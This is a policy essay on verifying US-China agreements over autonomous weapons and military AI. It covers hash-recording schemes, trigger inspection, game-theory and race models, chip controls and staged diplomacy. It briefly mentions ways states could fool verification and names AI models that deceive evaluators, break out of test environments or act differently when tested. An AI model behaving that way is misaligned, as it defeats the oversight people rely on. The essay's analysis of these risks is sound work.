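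Under the proposed scheme, the control station records what the operator saw, the operator's hands on the controls, the commands, and the identities of the operator and the responsible commander. The state keeps this recording. A "glass box", whose design is public, computes a hash of the recording, the same kind of digital fingerprint that a network tap would make of data-centre traffic. The box stores the hash with the time of the command and sends both to a second glass box on the weapon, which separately records when the weapon fires. Inspectors from a treaty organisation visit regularly to collect the hashes, without seeing the recordings. Months later, they can request the recording of a particular attack, chosen at random or after a complaint, and check that it produces the same hash.

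The scheme would expose a state that edited a recording after a bad strike, and a registered weapon that fired before its station issued a command. Altmann suggests watching for outward signs as well, such as reactions too fast for a person or swarms that would need an unrealistic number of operators. If 200 drones attacked separate targets within one minute, and a person needed 30 seconds to assess each target, the attack would need at least 100 operators. An army with only ten at the base would have difficulty explaining how people had assessed every target.

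In *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, Gubrud and Altmann concede that it is difficult to prove that a particular person gave a command, since a program could send it while an officer sat with both hands on the controls. A state could also keep a stock of unregistered weapons without glass boxes. Gubrud and Altmann answer that routine inspections and national intelligence should reveal any cheating large enough to threaten another country's security. This answer is more convincing for large aircraft than for small drones that workshops can build from commercial parts.

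Drones that destroy themselves in an attack are a particular problem because they also destroy the glass box. Altmann would have such a drone send its data to the control station before it strikes, but notes that the rules for these weapons still need to be devised. These drones are among the most common weapons in Ukraine, where both sides jam radio links. Jamming is one of the main reasons to let a drone finish an attack by itself, and it would also interrupt the data transfer that the scheme depends on.

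A spy who stole only the hashes would learn nothing useful, as Gubrud and Altmann say, but the times stored with them would show when and how often each station fired. Armed forces would probably want to withhold the times until the fighting was over.

Altmann expects the extra cost to be negligible, since armed forces already record their remote-controlled attacks. But in 2024, 11 years after the original proposal, Altmann still wanted engineers to develop the glass boxes and to study ways of cheating.

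### Inspecting only the trigger

In *AI Verification*, a paper for CSET, Mittelsteadt (2021) proposes a way to inspect a weapon's software without exposing all of it. A drone contains many systems, including those for navigation, communication, targeting and firing. Inspectors would examine only the systems that matter to the agreement, such as the one that releases the weapon. These would be "verification zones", and the rest would stay closed to inspectors as "quarantine zones". If a firing command could come only from a verification zone, inspectors could trace it back to a person. Otherwise, they would have to assume that AI might have sent it.

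Inspectors could also look for AI chips and find out which parts of the drone those chips control. To detect later changes, they could take a hash of the approved code and compare it with a hash of the drone's code at the next visit. A monitor fixed to the drone could measure the faint radiation that electronics give off while running code, and raise an alarm if the pattern changed.

This would catch a hidden connection between the targeting software and the trigger, and might catch an update. But an operator's command normally reaches a drone by radio and passes through its communications and operating systems, which armed forces guard closely. Mittelsteadt expects states to keep the operating system closed. Inspectors would then be unable to trace the command back to a person. Engineers might solve this with a separate receiver that released the weapon only on a code from the operator's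 own key, much as many American nuclear weapons need a code to be used. Inspectors could examine that receiver without examining the rest of the drone.

The method also misses everything that happens away from the drone. A drone will pass inspection even if software in a distant command centre picks the targets and an officer approves them without reviewing them.

Mittelsteadt accepts that a determined state could cheat and adopts the American arms negotiator Paul Nitze's standard that verification must detect a militarily significant violation in time for the other side to respond. Periodic visits would meet that standard for a fleet that took months to convert, but not for one that could be converted overnight.

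### Limits that outsiders can see

A ban on all armed uncrewed vehicles would be much easier to verify, because inspectors could look for bomb bays, guns and missile mounts under the wings without knowing anything about the software. Altmann thinks such a ban would be the best solution but that it is too late for one, because about 40 countries had armed drones by 2024 and won't give them up. Armed forces have also learned to attach explosives to small commercial drones, which look like civilian aircraft until someone arms them.

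A cap on numbers could work for large uncrewed ships and aircraft, which satellites can photograph at their bases. The 1990 Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, now defunct, capped tanks and combat aircraft and provided for inspections. Inspectors could not count small drones, which factories now make by the million. A cap would apply equally to remotely controlled and autonomous craft, so it would limit how much harm autonomy could do but would not show whether anyone was using autonomy.

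Governments could instead limit where and how autonomous weapons operate. The December draft at the UN called for limits on the types of target, the duration and area of an operation, and the number of attacks a weapon could make on its own. Such limits restrict the damage a weapon can do even if its software is poor. For example, a drone might be limited to searching five square kilometres for 20 minutes and firing twice.

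The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes banning autonomous weapons that target people and restricting all others to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships. Unlike a tank, which remains a military object, a civilian bus can become a lawful target while it carries soldiers, but may be carrying schoolchildren again by the time a weapon finds it. The ICRC complains that negotiators had removed this restriction on targets from the draft by August.

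Outsiders can often see where a strike took place and what it hit, but a government accused of breaking a rule on autonomous weapons can still claim that a person was flying the drone. To close this gap, the rule would have to cover all armed drones, however they are controlled, or the government would have to produce a reliable record of how the drone was controlled.

### A disputed strike

Suppose a drone from country A destroys a lorry near the border with country B and kills six aid workers. B says the drone's software picked the lorry by itself, while A says an officer approved the target. Both countries have promised to keep weapons under human control but have not agreed on how to check whether the promise is kept.

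Investigators could use the crater, the wreckage and a bystander's video to establish what kind of drone it was and when it struck. If B had intercepted radio signals, it might know that the drone was in contact with its base, but the link could have carried only video and no commands. Inspecting the drone's software now would not show what it was running at the time of the strike. B has no reason to believe A, and A could not prove its innocence even if it were telling the truth.

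If both countries had adopted Gubrud and Altmann's scheme, inspectors could request the recording and compare it with the stored hash:

| What the inspectors find | What it means |
|---|---|
| The recording matches its hash, and the command came before the shot | The control station sent a command |
| The recording does not match its hash | Someone changed the recording after the strike |
| The drone's box recorded a shot, but the station has no command | The drone fired by itself, or equipment failed |
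| There is no record at all | The drone was unregistered, its records were lost, or A is hiding them |

Suppose the recording matches. The lorry appeared on the screen at 14:02:10, labelled as a rocket launcher, and the officer pressed the button at 14:02:14. A has shown that its station sent a command and that the recording is genuine, so B's original accusation looks weak. But four seconds is hardly long enough to examine the picture, let alone ask whether civilians were nearby, so B can now argue that the software made the decision and the officer only confirmed it.

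Gubrud and Altmann would count this as a violation. Their standard requires the commander to hold fire unless he or she has enough information to identify combatants without relying on the machine's assessment. The promises governments have made are much looser, and A could plausibly claim to have kept all of them.

One recording can't settle whether the officer exercised judgement, because an experienced officer might recognise a real rocket launcher in four seconds. If the same officer had accepted all of the software's last 400 suggestions, usually within five seconds, the approval would look like a formality. Inspectors would need many recordings to show this pattern, so A would have to reveal far more about its operations than it would to defend a single strike.

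If A insists that a person approved the target, it must answer for that person's mistake. If it blames the software, it admits breaking its promise and is still responsible because, as the ICRC lawyer Georgia Hinds told KPBS, the commander remains accountable for an unlawful attack.

The answer may also come too late. Altmann would let A withhold the recording for months, though probably not much more than a year, so that it no longer helped B in the fighting. But B might retaliate within hours. A could release the recording early to calm the crisis, and a trusted intermediary holding the hash could confirm that nobody had edited it. Altmann suggests using such an intermediary as a confidence-building measure before any treaty exists. The United States and China would have to find one they both trusted and give it their hashes before any dispute arose.

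### Whether an uncheckable promise is worth having

Gubrud and Altmann note that states regularly respect the bans on expanding bullets, blinding lasers, and weapons whose fragments do not show up on X-rays, even though none of these bans has any compliance measures. CNAS (2022) notes that states have sought mutual restraint even at the height of total war.

A promise of human control can influence a government's own staff. Military lawyers can cite it when they review a new weapon, and it gives engineers grounds to object if they are asked to remove the human approval step. Designers may build in a control that would be expensive to add later. Gubrud and Altmann also argue that a declaration would buy time to work out more detailed limits before an arms race became uncontrollable.

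Sceptics can reply that the successful bans required armies to give up little of military value, such as weapons whose fragments don't show up on X-rays. Autonomy offers faster reactions and weapons that keep working when the enemy jams their radios. The legal scholar Sean Watts, whose study of past bans CNAS cites, found that governments have rarely managed to restrict weapons this effective. The Biological Weapons Convention and the old rules on submarine warfare are discouraging examples. A promise that can't be checked can even do harm if one side designs its forces around it and the other ignores it.

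Whether a promise holds therefore depends on how much a government would gain by breaking it. Neither Washington nor Beijing has an obvious reason to let software launch nuclear weapons, since a false alarm could lead to the destruction of the country that launched them. That makes the 2024 statement believable even without inspectors. The main exception would be a government that feared an attack might kill its leaders before they could respond. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter for this case, though by most accounts a few officers in a bunker still had to make the final decision. A promise about battlefield drones is much less believable, especially in a long war in which jamming makes remote control unreliable.

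How much doubt about compliance to accept is partly a political choice. Daley argues in *Proving the Negative* (2026) that technical evidence can reduce uncertainty but can't determine how much a government should tolerate. The paper adds that opponents of an agreement can present every imaginable way of cheating as proof that it is unverifiable. In *Arms control for artificial intelligence* (2023), Lamberth and Scharre consider a total ban on military AI unworkable but think states could prohibit particular uses if they were clear about what they were banning and could verify compliance.

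Clarifying the understanding between Trump and Xi would be much easier than verifying it. They could put it in writing and specify which actions are "major" and whether a person must approve each target or only the operation. Liao would like officials to work through concrete cases in which an AI error starts or prolongs a war, which would help them choose the definitions. The two presidents are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

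## How distrust between the great powers blocks agreement

Clearer definitions would help Washington and Beijing understand what they had promised each other, but would not make either trust the other to keep its word. Distrust is the usual explanation for why the two powers have agreed on so little about military AI. That distrust includes several doubts, and inspections can help with only some of them.

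### Intentions, detection and durability

A government may suspect that its rival will sign an agreement only to slow others down while continuing its own work in secret, as the Soviet Union did with biological weapons. Reassuring speeches do little to remove this suspicion, since a government that planned to cheat would make them too.

A government that believes its rival probably means well may still fear discovering cheating too late to respond. How much warning it gets depends on the technology. Missile silos took so long to build that a satellite passing over every few weeks gave plenty of warning. But if a secret training run takes three months and inspectors need six to confirm a suspicion, the rival will have a finished model before they can confirm that it cheated.

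Even an honest and well-monitored agreement may not last, because inspectors can report what a state is doing now but not what its next leader will want. President George W. Bush took the United States out of the ABM Treaty in 2002, and President Trump left the INF Treaty in 2019 after accusing Russia of violating it. China's leaders don't face competitive elections, but they too might lose interest in a limit once Chinese companies overtook American ones.

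### A game of restraint

Suppose two states must each decide whether to restrain their military AI or race ahead, without knowing what the other will do. The values below are invented. The first number in each cell is what state A gets, and the second is what state B gets.

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Both states do best if both hold back. Racing alone brings a military advantage, but it is also expensive and risks accidents, so its payoff is only 3. A state does worst if it holds back while the other races.

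If A thinks B will show restraint with probability *p*, restraint is worth 4*p* to A on average, and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. A should therefore show restraint only if 4*p* is at least 2 + *p*, that is, if *p* is at least 2/3. Two states that each put the chance of the other's restraint at 60% will both race, even though both would prefer an agreement.

Now suppose inspectors would detect a race early enough for the restrained state to start catching up, so that restraining alone is worth 1 instead of 0. Restraint is then worth 1 + 3*p*, and the threshold falls to 1/2. Because better detection lowers the trust they need, the same two states, with the same 60% confidence in each other, can now both restrain.

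The result changes if racing alone is worth 5. Racing is then worth 2 + 3*p*, which is more than restraint is worth at any value of *p*, even if A is certain that B will restrain. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Early detection doesn't help, because restraint is then worth 1 + 3*p*, which is still less than racing. It could help only if the other side responded fast enough to push the value of racing alone below 4. The response would then deter the racer, and the inspectors would only provide the warning.

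States usually deal with each other for many years, which makes restraint possible even in a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose a cheat collects 5 every year until inspectors catch it, after which both sides race for good. Let *t* be the chance of catching it in any year, and *q* the chance that the agreement survives the year if nobody is caught. Measured against a permanent race, honest restraint is worth 2/(1 − *q*) in total, and cheating is worth 3/[1 − *q*(1 − *t*)]. Restraint pays if

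*t* ≥ (1 − *q*)/(2*q*)

Doubt about whether an agreement will last can ruin it, even if inspectors could check it very well. If the agreement has a 90% chance of surviving each year, inspectors need only about a 6% chance of catching a violation to deter cheating. If its chance of surviving is 50%, they need a 50% chance of catching one. If its chance of surviving is below one in three, even perfect inspection fails, because a state that expects the agreement to collapse soon has little to lose by cheating first.

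The calculation also assumes that a state that cheats can be punished the next year. If a state believed that winning the race would put it permanently ahead, it would face the same choice as in the single round, where neither trust nor inspection is enough.

A shift in the technical lead also changes the values. In the original game, a state that became confident of winning a race might value a race between the two at 3 instead of 2. It would then restrain itself only if it thought the other was at least 75% likely to do the same.

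### What the race models add

In this game, a state either races or doesn't. Published models are usually about how many precautions the racers will abandon. In *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest value of *c* − *s* finishes first. Its AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

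A team gets 1 if it succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival succeeds. The number *e* is enmity. At 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at 1 it regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster. If *n* teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, each chooses

*s* = *μ*/(*en*)

or full safety if this comes to more than 1. The formulas in the paper give these chances of disaster when *μ* is 1, so that a team with no precautions can make up for the largest possible gap in capability:

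| | Enmity 1 | Enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Two teams, capabilities unknown | 50% | 0% |
| Two teams, capabilities public | 67% | 42% |
| Five teams, capabilities unknown | 80% | 60% |
| Five teams, capabilities public | 83% | 67% |

The race is safer when there are fewer teams and less enmity between them. More surprisingly, it is more dangerous when the teams know everyone's capabilities. The leader then takes only the safety precautions that its lead over the second team allows, and that lead is often small.

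In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, knowing more about how capable a rival is can make an AI race more dangerous. This is a reason to design inspections narrowly, not to do without them. An inspector needs to know whether a rival is keeping a promise, rather than how capable it is. A power meter or a sealed record could in principle show this while revealing little about how good the host's models are.

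Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) conclude in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* that states that learn about each other's capabilities may compete less if they discover they are far apart, or harder if they discover they are close. Races are usually more dangerous when a small lead in performance greatly improves the chance of winning. Leaders who believe that being a few months ahead in AI will settle the whole contest will be more inclined to skip precautions, whether or not they are right.

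The state that is behind may be the greater concern. According to *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a laggard that is only moderately hostile, or not very capable, leaves a risky technology unused unless it catches up with the leader, but strong hostility can remove that restraint. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, published in July 2026, supports this concern. On this view, export controls that keep China behind could also make it more willing to take risks, though a shortage of chips would limit the risks it could take.

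None of these models shows that the United States and China behave like the players. The models assume a finish line, which real AI development may not have, and their results depend on how much the players value winning and losing.

### Which game fits whose beliefs

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that a race to superintelligence would be a trust dilemma, in which each state prefers mutual restraint to every other outcome and races only because it expects the other to. They use "superintelligence" to mean AI far better than people at nearly every mental task, whereas the Trump administration's usage refers to AI in general.

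Advocates of an AI race assume that the first state to build a sufficiently advanced AI system would gain a decisive military advantage. If they are right, a rival with nuclear weapons has a strong reason to attack the project before it is finished. The leading state could reassure its rival by letting it keep up, perhaps through espionage, but then it would have no decisive advantage. A system able to defeat any army would also threaten its own makers if they lost control of it, and the few people who controlled it could use it to overthrow their own government.

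Winning alone is therefore not worth much. In the paper's example, mutual restraint is worth 10 to a state, racing alone 2, a race between both sides 1, and restraining alone 0. (The paper's table swaps the values for racing alone and restraining alone, which doesn't fit its argument.) With these values, a state should restrain if it thinks the chance that the other will too is more than one in nine. Katzke and Futerman conclude that verification could work even if it were far from perfect.

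The low threshold comes almost entirely from the large gap between 10 and 2, and a leader who worried less about the dangers would not accept it. Another of their examples shows how a cautious government could still race. Suppose it sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States doesn't. If it regards both outcomes as equally terrible, it should build. Inspections that lowered the chance of China building one to less than 10% would reverse the decision.

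Katzke and Futerman also think a project to build superintelligence would be easy to distinguish from civilian AI because it would need the largest data centres. This is the weakest part of their case, because companies already train commercial models in the largest data centres they can build, and a forbidden project might look like the next commercial model until it was nearly complete. They concede that cheaper or more scattered training would make control harder.

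*Racing to Ruin* (2026) presents an economic model in which companies follow a similar pattern. When the risk of disaster is high compared with profits, each firm wants to stop if and only if its rivals do. If firms can't reliably see whether their rivals have stopped, they fall into a war of attrition, each continuing in the hope that another will give up first.

The risk of restraint depends largely on how much a lead in AI would be worth, and experts disagree about that. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania, contains several positions on AI that can do most of what people can. James Fearon argues that even this would not let a country safely disarm a nuclear-armed rival, which could use decoys, move its weapons or keep them off computer networks. If Fearon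 is right, coming second is less dangerous than governments fear, and restraint is less risky. Karl Mueller replies, in effect, that beliefs matter more than facts, since a leader who wrongly expected such a disarming strike might still attack to prevent it.

The same collection contains opposing views on whether a faster AI race is more dangerous. Sarah Kreps thinks the greatest danger is a long period in which nobody knows how far the other side has got, so a fast and open race might be safer than a slow one. Miles Brundage thinks the danger is speed, because it leads companies and governments to cut corners. Brundage's view is more plausible while the race stays secretive, because Kreps's argument depends on openness, which competitors have little reason to provide.

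Hegseth's January strategy puts speed ahead of caution. That fits the game in which racing alone is worth 5, as does the ambition Qi sees in both countries. But some powerful people hold beliefs closer to the trust dilemma. In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and other American AI executives argued that companies might have to slow development of the most advanced models if safeguards fell behind.

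China's latest AI safety framework lists models that improve themselves, deceive their evaluators or break out of test environments as risks, according to the technology analyst Poe Zhao, whom The Indian Express interviewed in September. Official thinking has changed since the Geneva talks of 2024, where the Chinese delegation reportedly dismissed such fears. The framework is guidance rather than law, and its writers don't command the Chinese military, but it is evidence that both sides fear a common danger.

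For an agreement, both governments would need to share that fear strongly enough, and each would need to know that the other did. If one sees a common danger but the other sees a chance to gain an advantage, the second will race, and the first, expecting this, will race too. The prospects for agreement can also differ by weapon, since both sides have much more to gain from autonomous drones than from letting software launch nuclear missiles.

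### Chips and the charge of containment

The chip controls are Beijing's main evidence of bad American intentions. The most recent is the Commerce Department's November rule on chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security presents the rule as closing a gap in the existing restrictions (*BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology*, 2026).

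The rule requires a licence when a data centre anywhere in the world gives a company headquartered in China more than a set amount of computing power. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) puts the limit at 12 million units of "total processing performance", or roughly 760 Nvidia H100 chips. The rule can apply to chips that foreign companies bought and installed before it existed. Shipments of advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil also need licences, unless they are for American-owned companies. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) records that the rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump met Xi in Shenzhen.

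Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry said the rule departed from what the two leaders had agreed, and threatened countermeasures. The threat was credible because in October 2025, a month after the United States extended its export restrictions to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies, China had imposed sweeping controls on rare earths, metals that foreign factories badly need. Both sides then shelved these measures under a trade truce, which runs until 10 January 2027.

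Frequent changes in American policy add to doubts that any agreement would last. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes earlier Commerce Department advice that selling computing power as a service was outside its export rules, because the customer receives no goods, software or technology. It describes the November rule as a significant change. But the department now maintains that its rules have forbidden such rentals to Chinese companies since 2023, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). In January the department had begun to consider licences for some fairly advanced chips, such as Nvidia's H200, case by case (Baker McKenzie, *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*). In May it issued guidance that Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries need licences too (Quartz, 2026).

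American officials can reasonably say that they keep changing the chip export rules because buyers keep finding ways around them, but a Chinese negotiator might still conclude that an American promise about chips will hold for only a few months.

Beijing also struggles to tell who speaks for Washington. The department's own announcement said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule, and Treasury Secretary Bessent had complained of delays by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. In Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China’s access to AI chips*, Chen Hong of East China Normal University blamed domestic pressure and departmental power struggles. The economist Guo Shan said in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* that China sees an internal fight and doesn't know whom to talk to.

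In Shenzhen, Trump told Xi that there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge of things". The remark was friendly, but it also described the weakness of the relationship, which depends on both men staying in charge. Two weeks earlier the Democrats had won control of both houses of Congress, and CNA's analysts expect a more confrontational relationship once the new members take their seats in January.

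### Copying, spying and the fear of a frozen lead

American complaints are largely about theft. Companies accuse Chinese developers of unauthorised distillation, which means sending a rival's model many questions and training their own model on the answers. OpenAI said in early 2025 that it had evidence of DeepSeek doing this. Distillation avoids much of the cost of original research, so it can shrink a lead that took enormous amounts of compute to build. It is hard to prove from outside because each question looks like an ordinary customer's.

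The accusation matters for verification because the network-tap scheme would require a host to store the questions and answers that someone copying a model would want. An American company that believes Chinese developers have already copied its models this way will be slow to trust the scheme's secure facility.

In *Predictability Without Breakthrough*, Harding (2026), an analyst at the conservative Heritage Foundation, lists industrial espionage and smuggled chips among the reasons to doubt Chinese promises. He also reports that the United States told its whole delegation to throw away anything they had received or bought in China during May's summit in Beijing, probably for fear of hidden listening devices or other spying. Countries this suspicious of each other will not easily agree to put each other's electronics in their data centres.

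China, in turn, fears that a limit on AI would freeze America's lead. It can cite Amodei's September essay, *We must pace the frontier*, which combines a slower pace with blocking chip sales to China, restricting distillation and preventing the theft of models. Zhao told The Indian Express that Beijing would probably weigh both the safety benefits of such a plan and its effect on the competition. When Reuters asked about the calls to slow down, China's foreign ministry answered that threat narratives and vicious competition would disrupt AI governance. Zhao reads this as a reply to Amodei's language about China, not a position on any particular way of slowing down.

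More trust would not remove this fear. Suppose a cap left China permanently behind, so that mutual restraint was worth only 1.5 to it, while a race was still worth 2. China would then refuse even if it were certain that the United States would comply, because it would object to the terms themselves, which inspections cannot improve.

Evidence of what officials believe comes mainly from speeches and interviews, so it shows which suspicions exist but not how common they are. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) quotes Jeannette Chu, who handled export controls at the US embassy in Beijing from 2005 to 2010. Chu favours talks with China about AI, partly because they would help the United States understand China's vulnerabilities and how to exploit them. Reading this would confirm a Chinese official's fears and give them good reason to say as little as possible.

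### Two speeches in Shenzhen

Trump's and Xi's public positions on governing AI are far apart. Trump told the Asia-Pacific summit on 19 November that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI and would not allow anyone to stifle it. Anews' *US opposes ‘globalist regulation’ of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China* (2026) reports that he called the technology "almost completely good", with some bad elements that needed careful management, and said America led the world in it. Xi again called for AI to remain under human control. In the summer he had gone further and asked for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response systems, according to Daily Sabah's *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form*. The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) described the same division at the White House in September.

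The two leaders differ less than their speeches suggest. Trump also told Fox News that both wanted moderate regulation for safety and would work on it together. Xi's position commits China to little, since it sets no limit on Chinese models or weapons. A country that is behind in AI also has more to gain from international rules than the country ahead, and might like them less if it took the lead. But an agreement to allow foreign inspectors into American data centres looks unlikely for now, because Trump publicly rejected any international control of AI in his speech.

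### Nuclear limits without a successor

The wider state of arms control is not encouraging. New START expired in February 2026, and no treaty now limits the American and Russian nuclear arsenals. Inspections under the treaty had already stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, and Russia suspended its participation in February 2023, a year after it invaded Ukraine.

Trump wants a new nuclear agreement that includes China, which has refused for years. The Associated Press' *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* puts China's arsenal at more than 600 warheads, against more than 5,000 each for the United States and Russia. The Pentagon expects China to have 1,000 by 2030. Capping each country near its current number would make China's inferiority permanent, while an equal cap at the American level would let China build several thousand more warheads.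 China thus objects to nuclear limits for much the same reason it objects to limits on AI.

The United States has a similar problem because it must consider the Russian and Chinese arsenals together. Xi and Putin are closer to each other than either is to Trump, and China has helped support Russia's economy during the war in Ukraine. American planners who feared having to deter both countries at once would want a higher ceiling on the U.S. arsenal than on either rival's, which neither rival would accept.

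Presidents Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen on the same day as Trump's speech, the first such meeting. Their "Declaration toward Peace" says that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought, and promises a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. All three governments published the declaration, in versions that differ mainly in the order of the names (Ozimek, 2026, *Trump, Xi, Putin agree to peace declaration, pledge nuclear risk talks*). Its other points concern reform of the United Nations, fuel supplies and the immunity of state officials from international courts.

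The declaration sets no date for the dialogue and does not mention negotiating limits. Putin acknowledged that its goals were not ambitious and that nobody would have to comply, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Croucher (2026), in *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration*, points out that it mentions none of the current wars, whereas even the 1987 American-Soviet summit statement named Afghanistan. The United States, Russia, China, Britain and France had already signed a statement containing the declaration's central sentence in January 2022, seven weeks before Russia invaded Ukraine.

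An agreement on autonomous weapons would have to include Russia, which would also raise the amount of trust required. Suppose an agreement fails if any one of three states races, and each state needs to be two-thirds sure that both of the others will hold back. If the states decide independently, each must be about 82% sure of each of the other two.

### Agreements between enemies

Distrust has not always prevented agreement. Reagan and Gorbachev issued the original statement about nuclear war in November 1985, two years after Reagan had called the Soviet Union an evil empire. The INF Treaty followed in 1987 and led to the destruction of 2,692 missiles. START I, signed in 1991, cut long-range weapons. Mint's *Trump, Xi and Putin revive Reagan-Gorbachev nuclear pledge* credits the 1985 statement with helping to create the conditions for both treaties.

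The original pledge probably helped, but American and Soviet negotiators had already been meeting in Geneva since March 1985. The leaders in Shenzhen produced their sentence without any such negotiations under way. The original pledge also did not settle everything, since the 1986 summit in Reykjavik broke down over Reagan's plan for missile defences.

Even countries at war can reach agreements. In July 2022, five months after Russia invaded Ukraine, the two countries accepted a United Nations and Turkish plan to let Ukrainian grain leave by sea. Russian, Ukrainian, Turkish and UN inspectors searched the ships together near Istanbul, and almost 33 million tonnes of grain left Ukraine before Russia withdrew from the deal a year later. Neither side had to trust the other, because inspectors could see whether a ship carried grain or weapons, and either side could withdraw at short notice if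 the other cheated.

The United States and China have done something similar with AI on a much smaller scale. Sixteen days after Biden and Xi affirmed human control over nuclear weapons in 2024, the United States announced new chip controls and blacklisted 140 more organisations, most of them Chinese. The next day, China banned exports of several important metals to the United States. Neither government withdrew the statement on nuclear weapons. They also agreed on the incident channel this September while arguing about chips.

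The agreements that survived hostility either banned something neither side much wanted to do, or made cheating easy to detect and of limited value. A ceiling on training compute meets neither condition unless verification methods improve considerably.

An agreement can also build trust. In a 2022 article on the nuclear nonproliferation regime, Kaplow argues that states comply with security agreements only as long as others do, but are often unsure whether others are complying. A long record with few violations reduces that uncertainty. The United States and China have no such record on AI, and arguing over chips will not build one.

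## Competing plans for joining technical checks to diplomacy

To build a record of kept promises, Washington and Beijing would have to begin with one that both are willing to make. Strategists disagree about what it should be. Some would start so small that cheating would hardly matter. Others think AI is advancing too fast for small steps and want a strict treaty soon. Still others would rely mainly on threats, a technical lead or better defences at home. Six plans cover most of the debate:

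| Plan | Technology that must come first | What governments must negotiate | If the other side cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small steps | Almost none at the start, but monitoring equipment before any limits | Which incidents need a notice, then what to declare | Progress stops at that step |
| Early treaty | An inventory of AI chips, and equipment for inspectors | A ceiling on training and a ban on some research | Sanctions, then sabotage or force |
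| Deterrence | Good intelligence on rival projects, and ways to sabotage them | Little, apart from which projects would provoke an attack | Sabotage |
| A lead first | Better chips and models than the rival has | Nothing until the leader wants to bargain | Tighter export controls and faster development |
| United Nations process | Little at first, later checks that all members trust | Rules that nearly 200 countries can accept | Complaints to UN bodies |
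| Resilience first | Defences against cyberattacks, new diseases and accidents | Very little | The defences limit the damage |

### Small steps first

Experts involved in talks between the two countries tend to favour this plan. In Xiao, Sun and colleagues' *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026), a collection from Tsinghua University, Sun Chenghao advises the governments not to rush into detailed military talks, because nuclear forces are too secret and verification is too hard. Sun recommends that they build on the principles they already share and focus practical work on less sensitive subjects, such as grading the risks of AI models.

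Kyle Chan made a similar case at Brookings in October, according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026). Under his "selective sharing" proposal, the two sides would share limited information about incidents, some of it already public, before negotiating what each must disclose. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment suggested that engineers compare ways of testing models that behave differently when they detect a test.

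Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, sketch a path from such exchanges to binding limits. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian group that wants to stop the development of superintelligence for now. Their path starts with a joint declaration that includes a promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on power grids, banks, hospitals or elections. Later the two governments would tell each other in confidence, once a year, what their most consequential AI systems are for and where their data centres are. Scher and colleagues do not specify what must happen before each stage can begin. A version with conditions might look like this:

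| Step | What the two governments do | Condition for going on |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Incident notices | Run the incident channel, with a test call every month | Both sides answer promptly for a year, including during a political quarrel |
| 2. Joint research | Build monitoring equipment to a published design and let both sides' experts attack it | Neither side's experts can hide a large training run from it or use it to steal secrets |
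| 3. Declarations | List their largest data centres and announce their largest training runs | The lists agree with satellite pictures and records of chip sales |
| 4. Trial inspections | Open one site each, running only published models | False alarms are rare and neither side finds a leak |
| 5. A loose limit | Cap training above the largest run so far, for civilian and military models alike | Inspectors can detect a forbidden run early enough to support a lower cap |

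The first condition refers to a quarrel because China has refused calls during past quarrels. Under the cap in the fifth step, governments would give up very little at first, so either could stop there if it found the other cheating. Inspectors would also gain practice before anything important depended on them.

The plan is slow, but the computing needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds a year, according to an estimate that Scher and colleagues cite. If the first four steps took a year each, the same ability would need only 1/81 of the computing by the time limits began. A job that needs 100,000 of today's chips would then need about 1,200, and a data centre of that size can look like a hospital from above.

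The governments could save time by overlapping the steps, since engineers can start on the equipment while officials are still testing the telephone line. Some supporters don't expect to reach limits anyway. When asked at Brookings whether arms control was a suitable framework at this stage, James Lewis of the Center for European Policy Analysis, who has negotiated with China, replied, "The short answer is no," because the two sides see the risks differently and lack the data for such negotiations. Chan told The Straits Times that an arms control treaty for AI was very unlikely for the foreseeable future. If they are right, only the first three steps are useful, and they would reduce misunderstandings without limiting the competition.

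### Who would pay for the equipment and test it

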